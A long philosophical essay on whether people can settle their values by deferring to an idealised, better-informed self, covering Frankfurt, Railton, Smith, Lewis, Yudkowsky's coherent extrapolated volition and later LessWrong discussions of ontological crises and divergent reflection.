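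Frankfurt's account relies on the second-order volitions people have now, not those an idealised self would have. That leaves Alfred without an answer, since he doesn't know whether he wants his affection for Doggo to keep moving him. But he can want to be moved by whichever desire a better-informed Alfred would back. This is a second-order volition that doesn't specify the desire, and having it already distinguishes him from a wanton, who would act on whichever impulse was stronger.

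Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a higher-order desire is still only a desire, so we need a reason to think it represents the person better than the desires below it. Frankfurt had already suggested that a person can end the regress of higher-order desires by making a "decisive commitment" to one first-order desire, but Watson thought this arbitrary. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt conceded in 1988 that his account of the commitment had been "terribly obscure". The same objection applies to deferral. Alfred's wish to consult a wiser self is one more fact about him, like his habit of scratching Doggo behind the ears, and a defender of deferral has to explain why the wish should have more authority.

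### What to ask the adviser

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) uses an idealised adviser to define what is good for a person, leaving morality aside. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, faultless reasoning about means, and full information about his own body, mind, history and circumstances. He calls the resulting person A+, and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position.

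Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids, but would still want Lonnie to want them.

We ask A+ about A, rather than about himself, because the two may need different things. A+ doesn't want more information, since he knows there is none left to get, but he may well want A to look for some. Similarly, an Alfred who knew everything about Doggo would have no use for a book on alien robots but might tell the real Alfred to read one. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton designed his question to avoid the conditional fallacy, which is roughly the mistake of defining something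 by what would happen under certain conditions when those conditions would change it. Railton admits that some distortion may remain, because A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his present desires when he imagines being A.

In Railton's view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus recommends clear fluids, but the recommendation isn't what makes them good for Lonnie. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear fluids, so he drinks them and feels better without consulting anyone.

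It is less obvious that Alfred's adviser has anything to report. Railton could say that facts about Alfred, including how his concern for animals would develop as he learned more, play the same role as Lonnie's dehydration. If those facts leave the matter open, the adviser would be choosing for Alfred. steven0461's description of deferral is compatible with the adviser either reporting a fact or making a choice.

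As Loeb (1995) explains, Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means roughly as much criticism and correction by facts and logic as possible. The test depends on what the treated person would still want, without an adviser. A desire for more information presumably wouldn't survive a treatment that supplied all of it, so Brandt's test seems open to the problem that Railton tried to avoid.

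*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) cites Lin as arguing that an account of welfare can do without idealisation. This seems right for Lonnie. He wants to feel better and is wrong about how, so his own aim already counts against the milk. But Alfred wants Doggo's happiness for its own sake, so he can't settle his question by checking whether Doggo's happiness serves a further aim.

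### Valuing something and being moved by it

Three philosophers debated a related idea in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). David Lewis's contribution (later published online as Lewis 2009) holds that our values are exactly the things we would tend to value in ideal conditions, which means after imagining them as fully and vividly as we can. For Lewis, valuing something is desiring to desire it, a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense.

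People in Lewis's ideal conditions express their own attitude and don't advise anybody else. But his conditions are much milder than Railton's, because Alfred needs to know Doggo well but doesn't need to know everything. Alfred could partly meet them this evening by imagining years of looking after Doggo while fully knowing what Doggo is, and seeing whether he still wants to want Doggo's happiness.

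Michael Smith argued that someone who judges an action desirable either has some motive to do it or is irrational. The motive may be weak, and other motives may outweigh it. Exhaustion, illness, apathy or despair can also remove it altogether. Smith counts this as a kind of irrationality, because a perfectly rational agent would not lose the motive in this way.

Smith answers an objection that he drew from Philippa Foot. Under the rules of etiquette, if you receive a letter written in the third person, you should reply in the third person. You can know this and not care. Smith therefore distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it, which means, very roughly, wanting to do what the norm requires. The fourth step of deferral requires more than recognition. If Alfred learns his wiser self's verdict on Doggo but cares no more about it than he might about the rule for letters, he knows what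 the adviser thinks but hasn't deferred.

In later work, Smith used an adviser much like Railton's. He argued that what you have reason to do is what a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your actual circumstances.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Philosophers use idealised selves mainly to say what is good or valuable. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed having a superintelligent AI work out what such selves would want. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, but says Fred wants box B in another sense, which he calls Fred's *volition*.

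In the box example, Fred is missing only one fact. But Yudkowsky also asks about Fred's volition on the design of an AI, and Fred is a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education even to understand the question. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person who supposedly has it. Fred would readily agree with a short-distance volition after an explanation, while a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to him.

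An AI would need a procedure for getting from Fred's brain to his volition. Yudkowsky warns that calling a procedure a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" doesn't make it one. Someone could give that name to a process that imagines replacing Fred with a potted plant and then decodes the waving of its leaves.

Yudkowsky calls the result for humanity our coherent extrapolated volition. It is what we would wish for with more knowledge, quicker minds and more time spent growing up together, and if we were closer to the people we want to be. The AI should act on these wishes where they agree. Railton's account doesn't require us to be more the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would extrapolate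 a Fred with less hatred, who would be horrified by the plan, and would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Railton's A+ has more information than A and reasons better about means, but he isn't made a nicer person. Railton accepts that some people's good might include things that the rest of us find repulsive.

Yudkowsky also wants our wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The procedure would check whether Fred wants a certain desire to count before determining his volition. This gives Fred some control over the second step, the choice of adviser.

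Some of Yudkowsky's other rules limit how far anyone should trust the adviser. A human friend shouldn't go beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". For an AI, he thinks a distant future self should have much more power to say "stop" than to say "do this". An 80% chance that our far-off selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, might justify protecting the cheesecakes we have, but probably not filling our lives with cheesecake. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

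In a comment on *a brief tutorial on preferences in ai*, steven0461 read the proposal more simply, as simulating a smarter version of a person and asking it what its utility function is. They saw no reason to look at behaviour. But with this wording, we would ask the smarter self about its own goals, while Railton's argument suggests that we should ask what it wants for the person it came from. The difference may not matter if its utility function ranks whole ways the world could go, since these would include the less-informed person's life.

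| Account | What it changes about the person | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Nothing | Which of their desires they want to be moved by |
| Brandt | Corrects their desires by facts and logic | What the corrected person still wants |
| Railton | Adds full information and faultless reasoning about means | What the adviser would want the actual person to seek |
| Lewis | Adds vivid imagination of the thing in question | What we would then want to want |
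| Smith's later view | Makes them fully rational | What the adviser would want the actual person to do |
| Yudkowsky | Adds knowledge, speed of thought, better character and more time growing up with others | What people would wish for, where their wishes agree |

### Two robots that can talk

A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* tested steven0461's account with two more robots. Both behave much like the grid robot, but they can also answer questions.

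When asked which system should decide what it wants, the first robot says it would like a version of itself that is better able to answer, and perhaps smarter, nicer to strangers and less likely to miss moral considerations. Since it isn't smart enough to describe this version properly, it suggests that the questioner read its source code to find out what it means by "right", and then "goes right back to zapping blue".

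The second robot says it wants to decide for itself. When the questioner asks what it wants to do, it lists making babies happy, getting its grandmother out of a burning building without killing her, and a few other things. It then decides that this is too complicated and refers the question to the version of itself that it currently thinks is smart enough to answer. If the questioner asks it to clarify that reply, it "just blows up".

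The commenter concluded that deferring to a better-informed self might generate human preferences, but isn't a general procedure for extrapolating preferences. An engineer who trusted what the first robot said would build a wise and kind adviser for a machine that only shoots at blue.

The first robot's speech is close to what steven0461 said a person could say, so the words alone don't distinguish the robot from a person. The robot also differs from an unwilling addict, whose sincere wish to quit affects what she does even if she always gives in. She struggles, and she might throw her drugs away or ask a friend for help. The robot does nothing like this, so its speech is no better evidence of a sincere wish than a recording would be.

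The human-level module that Alexander imagined adding to his robot would be a better match for the addict, because it can judge what the robot does but has no access to the laser. Alexander wrote that if the module had decided it was on a holy quest against blue, it would be horrified and ashamed to see itself shooting yellow things through the lens.

An engineer could connect the first robot's speech to its laser by changing the utility function so that it counts only the cells the adviser classifies as blue. Suppose cell two contains a blue crate and cell five a blue hologram. If the adviser says that only paint counts, doing nothing scores −1, shooting the crate scores −0.1 and shooting the hologram scores −1.1, so the robot shoots the crate and then stops. If the adviser says that light counts too, the robot shoots the crate and then keeps firing at the hologram.

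For the deferral to be the robot's own, the adviser has to be a development of the robot itself, and the robot needs some way to reject a bad adviser. If the adviser is an engineer with a radio, the robot is under remote control. Fred would object to the potted plant, and if the aliens offered Alfred a "wiser Alfred" whom they had brainwashed into loving robots, he would object and could explain why.

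The second robot can't do this, because it can't answer even the first question about its adviser. But people also run out of answers fairly quickly. Someone who says they want to defer to a smarter version of themselves may have no good definition of "smarter", and may not know which of many possible smarter versions they mean. So requiring people to define the adviser is too strict, and it is more reasonable to require that they can look at particular candidates and accept some and reject others for reasons. People can do this to different degrees, and nobody in the thread said how much is enough.

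The adviser's answer also has to cause the action, not merely agree with it. Suppose the first robot's adviser would say that holograms count. The robot shoots the hologram, as the adviser would like, but it would have done so whatever the adviser said. Frankfurt's willing addict is in a similar position, since he would have the craving even if he didn't want it. *Frankfurt's Theory* calls the match between his craving and his second-order volition a happy circumstance.

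But it would be too strict to require that nothing else could have led to the same action. As Greenspan explains, Frankfurt gave examples in which somebody acts on a decision he made for his own reasons, although causes he doesn't know about would have led him to do the same thing anyway. The action still seems to be his own, because his decision actually produced it.

In the same thread, Richard Kennaway described how people's thoughts about goals might affect their actions. On his theory, people contain a large hierarchy of control systems, fewer than a dozen levels deep, where the output of a higher system sets the target for a lower one. By deciding that holograms don't matter, a person could reset the target of the system that moves their hand. The first robot has no higher system that could change its target of zero blue cells.

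The connection between judgement and action doesn't have to be perfect. On Smith's account, somebody who is too depressed to do what they judge best still makes a genuine judgement, because in normal conditions it would move them to act. The first robot doesn't meet this standard, because its speech wouldn't affect its laser under any conditions.

### Pleasure and pain as a fixed point

The commenter who called the question about the grid robot moot hoped that pleasure and pain can anchor people's goals. If they can, people might not need an adviser. If Alfred has a toothache, learning that his tooth consists of quantum fields won't make the ache unreal. Pain would then give a person's goal something to refer to in every model, as a fixed set of sensor readings does for an agent that changes its model.

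This works well for Lonnie. He is wrong about milk and doesn't know he is dehydrated, but he is right that he feels miserable. Railton also thinks physical and psychological well-being are among the things that matter to us most, and most reliably, even after reflection.

Deferring to a better-informed self works less well for wishes that aren't about one's own feelings. Another commenter in the thread imagined two pills, one that would turn you into a masochist and one that would presumably make you willing to murder, and expected you to react to them very differently. If you cared only about pleasure and pain, you would object to the murder pill only if it led to unpleasant feelings, such as those of being in prison. But most people would refuse it even if they were sure to enjoy the results and never get caught, because they don't want to kill anyone.

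Alfred's wish is about *Doggo's* feelings. He can be certain that his own toothache is real, but that doesn't tell him whether the processes inside Doggo amount to pleasure, something a little like it, or nothing. A better model may well make this question harder, since he had no doubts when he thought Doggo was a puppy. The commenter's suggestion therefore protects selfish goals from changes of ontology much better than it protects concern for others.

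A person may also enjoy something without wanting that pleasure to motivate her. Even if the unwilling addict enjoys the drug and no new theory could persuade her that she doesn't, she would still rather the pleasure didn't control her.

### Stated and revealed preferences

The unwilling addict says she wants to abstain but takes the drug. Her *stated* preference is to abstain, while her *revealed* preference, the one her choices suggest, is for the drug. steven0461 thought that many people on LessWrong, some of them very smart, wrongly believed it irrational for the two to differ.

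Suppose a person who isn't thinking much about moral philosophy behaves much like a robot with a certain utility function. According to steven0461, this gives the person no reason to keep pursuing that function if they decide they don't want to, since rational agents can be indifferent to their own preferences.

However, people often have mistaken or flattering ideas about themselves. *On the limits of idealized values* also describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but doesn't know that the feeling comes from a desire to impress people. If someone asked her what she wanted, she would sincerely name the cause. Her behaviour might be more informative, for example if she lost interest whenever nobody was watching.

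Deferral can take account of what a person's behaviour reveals without making behaviour the final authority. Railton's A+ knows A's whole history and psychology, so he knows what A did as well as what A said about it. A wiser Betty would notice when her enthusiasm faded and treat this as evidence about her motives, but she might still conclude that the cause was worth supporting for better reasons.

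Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their planning mistakes applies to answers as well as actions, because talking is also behaviour. A planner can explain any sincere speech as a mistake, or as noise the agent makes before it shoots something. Giving special weight to what people say on reflection is therefore one more normative assumption. It is attractive because people generally accept it about themselves, but steven0461 can't derive it from the fact that people answer questions, since the first talking robot answers questions too.

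One reader summarized steven0461's position as saying that our "actual values" come from our being philosophers, not from our being consequentialists. "Philosopher" must have a broad meaning here, or most people would have no actual values. Alfred counts as one if he can wonder whether he should still care about Doggo and let the answer change what he does. The grid robot is a consequentialist but can't do either.

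Someone else replied that this would give people very diverse values, because philosophical intuitions vary much more from person to person than primitive desires do. They added that their own "philosophical" values seemed to give a lot of weight to their "primitive" ones. A person like that could defer to a wiser self and learn that food, comfort and company matter about as much as they always thought, while another person's wiser self might tell them to give up all three.

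## Whether reflection gives people one answer

Alfred can defer to a wiser self on his question about Doggo, but he could become many different wiser selves. Deferring settles what he wants only if they would all give the same answer. Otherwise, he is still picking the answer himself when he picks which self to ask.

### Keeping the everyday model

Wei Dai discussed the human version of the problem in 2012, when he described the coin-collecting robot. On his account, the basic parts of people's everyday model of the world are oneself, other people and dumb matter. Somebody's pain appears in the model like a label attached to that person. A person can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from everything else. Particles carry no such labels, so an agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

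Wei Dai thinks people who learn physics keep their everyday model of the world, together with the values that depend on it, and add rules for using physics in particular situations. A doctor reading an MRI scan may think about hydrogen atoms in a magnetic field and still worry about the patient in the ordinary way. Wei Dai calls this arrangement rather clever, because it lets people use modern physics without deciding which patterns of particles are pain, or which pattern is oneself.

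He expects it to fail once minds and bodies no longer match one to one. Suppose a machine copies Alfred, and both Alfreds wake up remembering that they were saving for retirement. Neither can work out who should get the money from his wish to look after himself. A complete physical description of the two wouldn't help, since nothing in it would be labeled "self". A commenter gave the example of someone who wants to weigh everyone's views equally and must decide whether a thousand copies of one voter get a thousand votes. Group minds with no clear boundaries between members would be even harder cases.

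People often cite loss of faith in God as an ontological crisis that humans survive. Wei Dai thought it a mild one at most, because the new ontology is just the old one without God. Somebody replied that it could be worse if pleasing God had always outranked everything else. The believer would never have had to work out how other good things compare, and would now have to rely on preferences that had never decided anything before.

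Wei Dai also doubted that a better procedure exists. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they would accept a translation of their values only if it followed from some principle. But evolution put the everyday model together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate values from it into another model. He suggested that despair might then be a reasonable response. One reader answered that learning about atoms had never made it hard to eat an apple. Another pointed to questions that already cause trouble, such as when a fetus can feel pain and which animals can.

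### Rescuing warmth

Yudkowsky argues against this sort of despair in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines that people value warmth for its own sake, and want the world to be warm even where nobody feels it. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing bouncing particles gives nobody a warm feeling, so some people conclude that heat doesn't exist and that their sensation of it was an illusion. Others conclude that warm water was warm all along and that they now know what its warmth consists of. They still value warmth, and make a habit of imagining it whenever they imagine fast particles.

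Yudkowsky recommends the habit, saying that when X turns out to be made of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. He points out that "there is no such thing as heat" sounds like a result in physics but includes the value judgement, which no experiment supports, that warmth is worth caring about only if it is a basic property of the universe.

Yudkowsky defends his own judgement by comparing three agents. The first is confused. It has feelings about warmth, has learned the physics, and wants to resolve the tension between the two. It could become an agent that has no feelings about warmth and doesn't want any, or one that feels about particle motion the way people feel about warmth. Yudkowsky admits that both would be reflectively consistent, meaning that neither would want to change, so a desire for consistency doesn't determine which one the confused agent should become.

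At this point the argument rests on intuition. Yudkowsky asks people who haven't yet adopted any explicit rules whether it seems sensible to end up as an agent that values nothing, and expects them to say no. An agent that had already dropped warmth would not be persuaded by this, just as an agent that had kept it would not be persuaded to drop it. He accepts that his position is also circular, because he says people *should* rescue their values, and "should" is itself one of the notions that need rescuing.

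His argument relies on intuition, which would be a defect in a proof that everybody must keep warmth, but he doesn't offer such a proof. Anyone who is still confused has to start from what seems reasonable to them, whatever they end up deciding. The argument can therefore persuade only people who share the intuition, and somebody with a strong taste for austerity might give up warmth without making a mistake.

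Heat is also an unusually easy case, because particle motion does everything people expected heat to do, such as melting ice and spreading from hot things to cold ones. Yudkowsky mentions a harder case, where people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. He thinks that by default they would go on valuing both, as two physical kinds of warmth. But learning how different the two are might also change how people feel about one of them, and then it is less obvious what they should value in place of the original "heat". Blue light and blue paint raise much the same problem for the grid robot. By default it would object to both kinds of blue, but Yudkowsky lets other considerations override the default, and the robot's goal doesn't determine whether they should.

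He also suggests asking what you would think if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told you to panic about it. For Doggo, the answer depends on what that childhood was like. Children who grew up with half-built puppy minds as pets would probably care about them, while those who had them as toys might not.

### Going back past a mistake

People can sometimes do better than look for the nearest substitute. Suppose someone believes that heat is a fluid called caloric, and concludes that caloric makes warm things good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for whatever most resembles it, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky thinks they should go back to the feeling they had before they heard of caloric and attach it to particle motion. Similarly, a person who identified goodness with what God wants, and then stopped believing in God, could look for the closest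 thing to a God or return to the feelings about right and wrong they had before the theory. Each choice is again consistent on its own terms, as is lamenting God's absence forever, but Yudkowsky expects a confused person to find returning to the earlier feelings most appealing.

This is an advantage over the grid robot, whose preference about cells is its whole goal, with no earlier feeling about blue underneath it. Yudkowsky describes aliens in a similar position, who are born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are right. If they begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything, they have no morality without her to fall back on. They might settle for a queen who knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows as much as possible.

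It isn't always clear how far back to go. Yudkowsky's Alice believes in private property and is troubled to learn that her body constantly swaps atoms with the air. She didn't reach her belief through any obvious factual mistake, so she might reasonably keep the theory, say that atoms can be owned, and stop worrying about the exchange. Yudkowsky lists three rules that someone extrapolating her values could follow: keep explicit moral theories unless that takes an enormous stretch, distrust theories that came from fragile reasoning, or keep only the feelings.

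He notes that babies aren't born believing that all sapient beings have rights, and that historically this belief may owe a good deal to the idea that God created human souls equal. Throwing out every theory with a mistake in its past could therefore throw out some of the best ones. But many people's moral theories are incoherent or cruel. One suggestion is to work out where each rule leads and show one person the results, since that person's horror would settle the matter. Arbital includes the counterargument that an ancient Greek might recoil from a future in which people think little of glorious death in battle. The choice of rule would then depend on who looked at the results.

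### Can one adviser compare every life?

Even with an agreed rule, an adviser might be unable to determine what is good for a person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that it is "unworkable" to define a person's good by what they would prefer if fully informed. Rosati (1995) asks whether we can evaluate our options only from inside the lives they offer us, when determining our real good seems to require a wider view.

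Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post on this debate, presents Sobel's argument as a series of cases. Suppose Alfred is choosing between a life at sea and a life in a monastery. An adviser who has lived neither life may lack information that comes only from living them. An adviser who lives one after the other arrives at the monastery with a sailor's memories, so it doesn't learn what the monastery would be like for an Alfred who had never been to sea. If it forgets the first life before starting the second, it can judge each from within, but its judgements at different times may conflict, and something has to combine them.

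Murphy (1999) quotes another worry from Sobel, that we can value things as we do partly because we have limits an ideal adviser would lack. For example, a monk's patience may matter to us partly because our own time is short.

Gwern replies that the argument assumes an adviser who never makes a mistake, and that no moral theory could meet this standard. He uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some non-trivial property. If lives can be as complicated as programs, no judge can assess all of them correctly. Someone who follows simple rules about saving people would face the same problem with a bomb that will go off if a certain program ever halts. An argument that refutes every moral theory probably sets too high a standard, so Gwern drops the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake.

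A commenter thought the problem was exaggerated, because anybody can see that a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Gwern answered that anybody can also see that a program consisting of the word "halt" will halt, without having solved the halting problem. The two points are compatible, and they suggest that the adviser would manage many comparisons and fail at some. Anton Tupa defends the adviser more fully in a 2006 thesis that Gwern describes, arguing that it could know as a matter of fact what a life is like, and judge it well, without taking the point of view of the person living it.

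The reply that seems best keeps the idea of an adviser but concedes that the adviser may not always have one answer. Another commenter noted that a good definition of baldness doesn't classify every head, and that an account of wellbeing needn't rank every pair of lives. If some of a person's well-informed selves recommend the sea and others the monastery, the two lives may be incomparable.

### Why improve the adviser?

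In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that our attitudes *make* things valuable should want to improve those attitudes first. His example, quoted in the discussion under *Against utilitarianism*, is a watch. We keep its battery charged because we want it to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if an ideal Alfred's attitude makes Doggo worth caring about, there is no independent fact for that attitude to match, and it is unclear why he should be better informed than the actual Alfred.

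*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) uses cases to show why what we actually want can fail to benefit us, and similar cases can answer Enoch. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. Desires are about things, and she is wrong about the thing she desires. Giving her the facts lets her desires respond to the marriage she would really have, and they are still her desires.

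That justifies telling Alfred everything about Doggo, but it doesn't obviously justify the other improvements philosophers make to the adviser, such as vivid imagination, empathy or a calm mood. If there is no independent truth about what to value, a calm mood can't bring Alfred closer to it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it odd for an inquiry's end point to make its own answer true. Such an inquiry could end in the conclusion that we should make as many bricks as possible, and that conclusion would then be correct.

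Enoch's point also matters if we let the adviser make mistakes. If the adviser's verdict is what makes an answer correct, the adviser can't be wrong, and two advisers who disagree are both right. If the adviser can be wrong, there is some fact for it to report, and Alfred could in principle look for that fact without it. The commenter who wrote about baldness suggested that things like fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy might explain what well-informed people come to want, and that we could then study those things directly.

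### Wiser selves who disagree

In his writing on idealised values, Carlsmith imagines a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which it thinks are probably not conscious. It mentions happiness and abstract jazz but can't explain the appeal to him. Carlsmith could create a world of frolicking puppies instead, but the descendant tells him this would be a terrible mistake. He sees no obvious way to tell whether it has understood something precious or gone wrong.

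Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Railton's fully informed adviser can't want you to have a desire that would be irrational for you, so you must be able to acquire the desire rationally. What the adviser can reasonably want for you is therefore limited by what it can reliably convey. The galaxy brain couldn't recommend the mirrors unless it could explain them. This makes the adviser less alien, but its recommendations now depend partly on how good it is at explaining.

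The order in which people learn things could matter as much as how much they learn. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call reading it a kind of brainwashing beforehand and an insight afterwards. Alfred, too, might reach different views of Doggo by learning the same facts in a different order. If he starts with a decade of neuroscience, he might come to see Doggo as a machine with some interesting parts. But if he first lives with Doggo for a decade, the neuroscience might look to him like a description of a friend.

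Alfred could choose between these paths by his present attitudes, but he may be torn about that too, and his present view of how to reflect could itself be wrong. He could instead ask which path an ideal Alfred would choose, but that test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips will usually approve of the brainwashing, because it led to a life spent on paperclips.

Carlsmith replies that the disagreement may be limited. None of the selves he might plausibly become wants to torture cats or spend its life eating bricks, so those would be mistakes for him even if the selves disagree about mirrors. Where they do disagree, he thinks people have to choose which advisers to trust, and that this choice partly creates their values. A reader added that deferring makes more sense for people who are unsure, because someone with firm convictions could lose them to a procedure whose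 outcome is somewhat arbitrary.

A more hopeful recent claim is that very different minds would converge. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, the researcher known as davidad proposes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models grasped what it is to be good, whereas earlier ones had only mirrored human values. A natural abstraction is a concept that many kinds of mind would form because of how the world is. If goodness is one, it might matter less which adviser Alfred picks. But these models learned from much of the same human writing, so agreement among them is weak evidence about minds with other origins. A shared concept of goodness could also leave borderline cases open, as a shared concept of baldness does.

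The thread under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* gives a reason to expect less agreement. One commenter said that philosophical intuitions vary more from person to person than primitive desires do, and expected some of the resulting value systems to be simple and others not. In another discussion that year, Wei Dai used himself as an example. He felt boredom, but on reflection he wasn't sure he wanted a future that respected it. He suspected that he disliked the thought of people enjoying the same thing over and over mainly because he wanted to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. Someone else replied that the two of them might reach different answers because one would start by protecting his complicated values and the other by weakening that protection.

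People can disagree even if each of them has a single definite answer, as Wei Dai and the other man could about boredom. But most people also have conflicting intuitions, including about which intuitions to trust. If small differences in where they start can lead two people to different conclusions, small differences in what Alfred reads first could change the conclusion he reaches.

### Does asking reveal anything?

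steven0461's proposal began from the fact that we can ask people what they want. *A short dialogue on comparability of values* (2023) questions how much that achieves. One speaker says that a candlelit dinner and a sunset walk must be comparable, because you can ask a person to choose. The other replies that you can also ask whether a mile is heavier than an hour. When the first speaker says that values show up in actions as well as answers, the second imagines a room with two buttons, one labelled "one mile is heavier than one hour" and the other "vice versa". A person could press one of them, and we would learn nothing about the weight of a mile.

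In the comments, the post's writer connected the post to the exchange between Wei Dai and steven0461. Inferring preferences from people's actions gives a messy, selfish picture that they wouldn't endorse, and the post was meant to show that inferring preferences from what people say when asked is "also kind of meaningless". A commenter agreed that asking provides no more information than watching an artificial choice, since both try to infer something that doesn't exist from something easy to observe.

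The dialogue shows that getting an answer isn't enough to make a question meaningful, but it doesn't show that questions about values are like the question about the mile. The last reply points out, roughly, that the buttons' physical effects have nothing to do with their labels, whereas a choice about your own life affects things you already care about; for example, pressing the button for dinner gets you dinner.

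Asking Alfred whether his wish for a happy puppy covers Doggo also does more than watching him would, because he may think about it and reach an answer he didn't have before. That answer then affects whether he takes Doggo to the park. So the question is sensible to ask, but it would be just as sensible if Alfred were making up his mind as he went along.

So even after these objections, a person differs from the grid robot in having a way to choose an answer, though it only sometimes leads to a unique one. Alfred can notice that his wish no longer fits, go back to what he cared about before he had a theory of Doggo, and reject an adviser who has plainly been brainwashed. If every adviser he would accept on reflection tells him not to take Doggo apart for fun, he has an answer, even if he hasn't worked it out yet. But if only half of them would grieve for Doggo, he has to decide for himself,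 and no further fact about Doggo would show that he had chosen wrongly.
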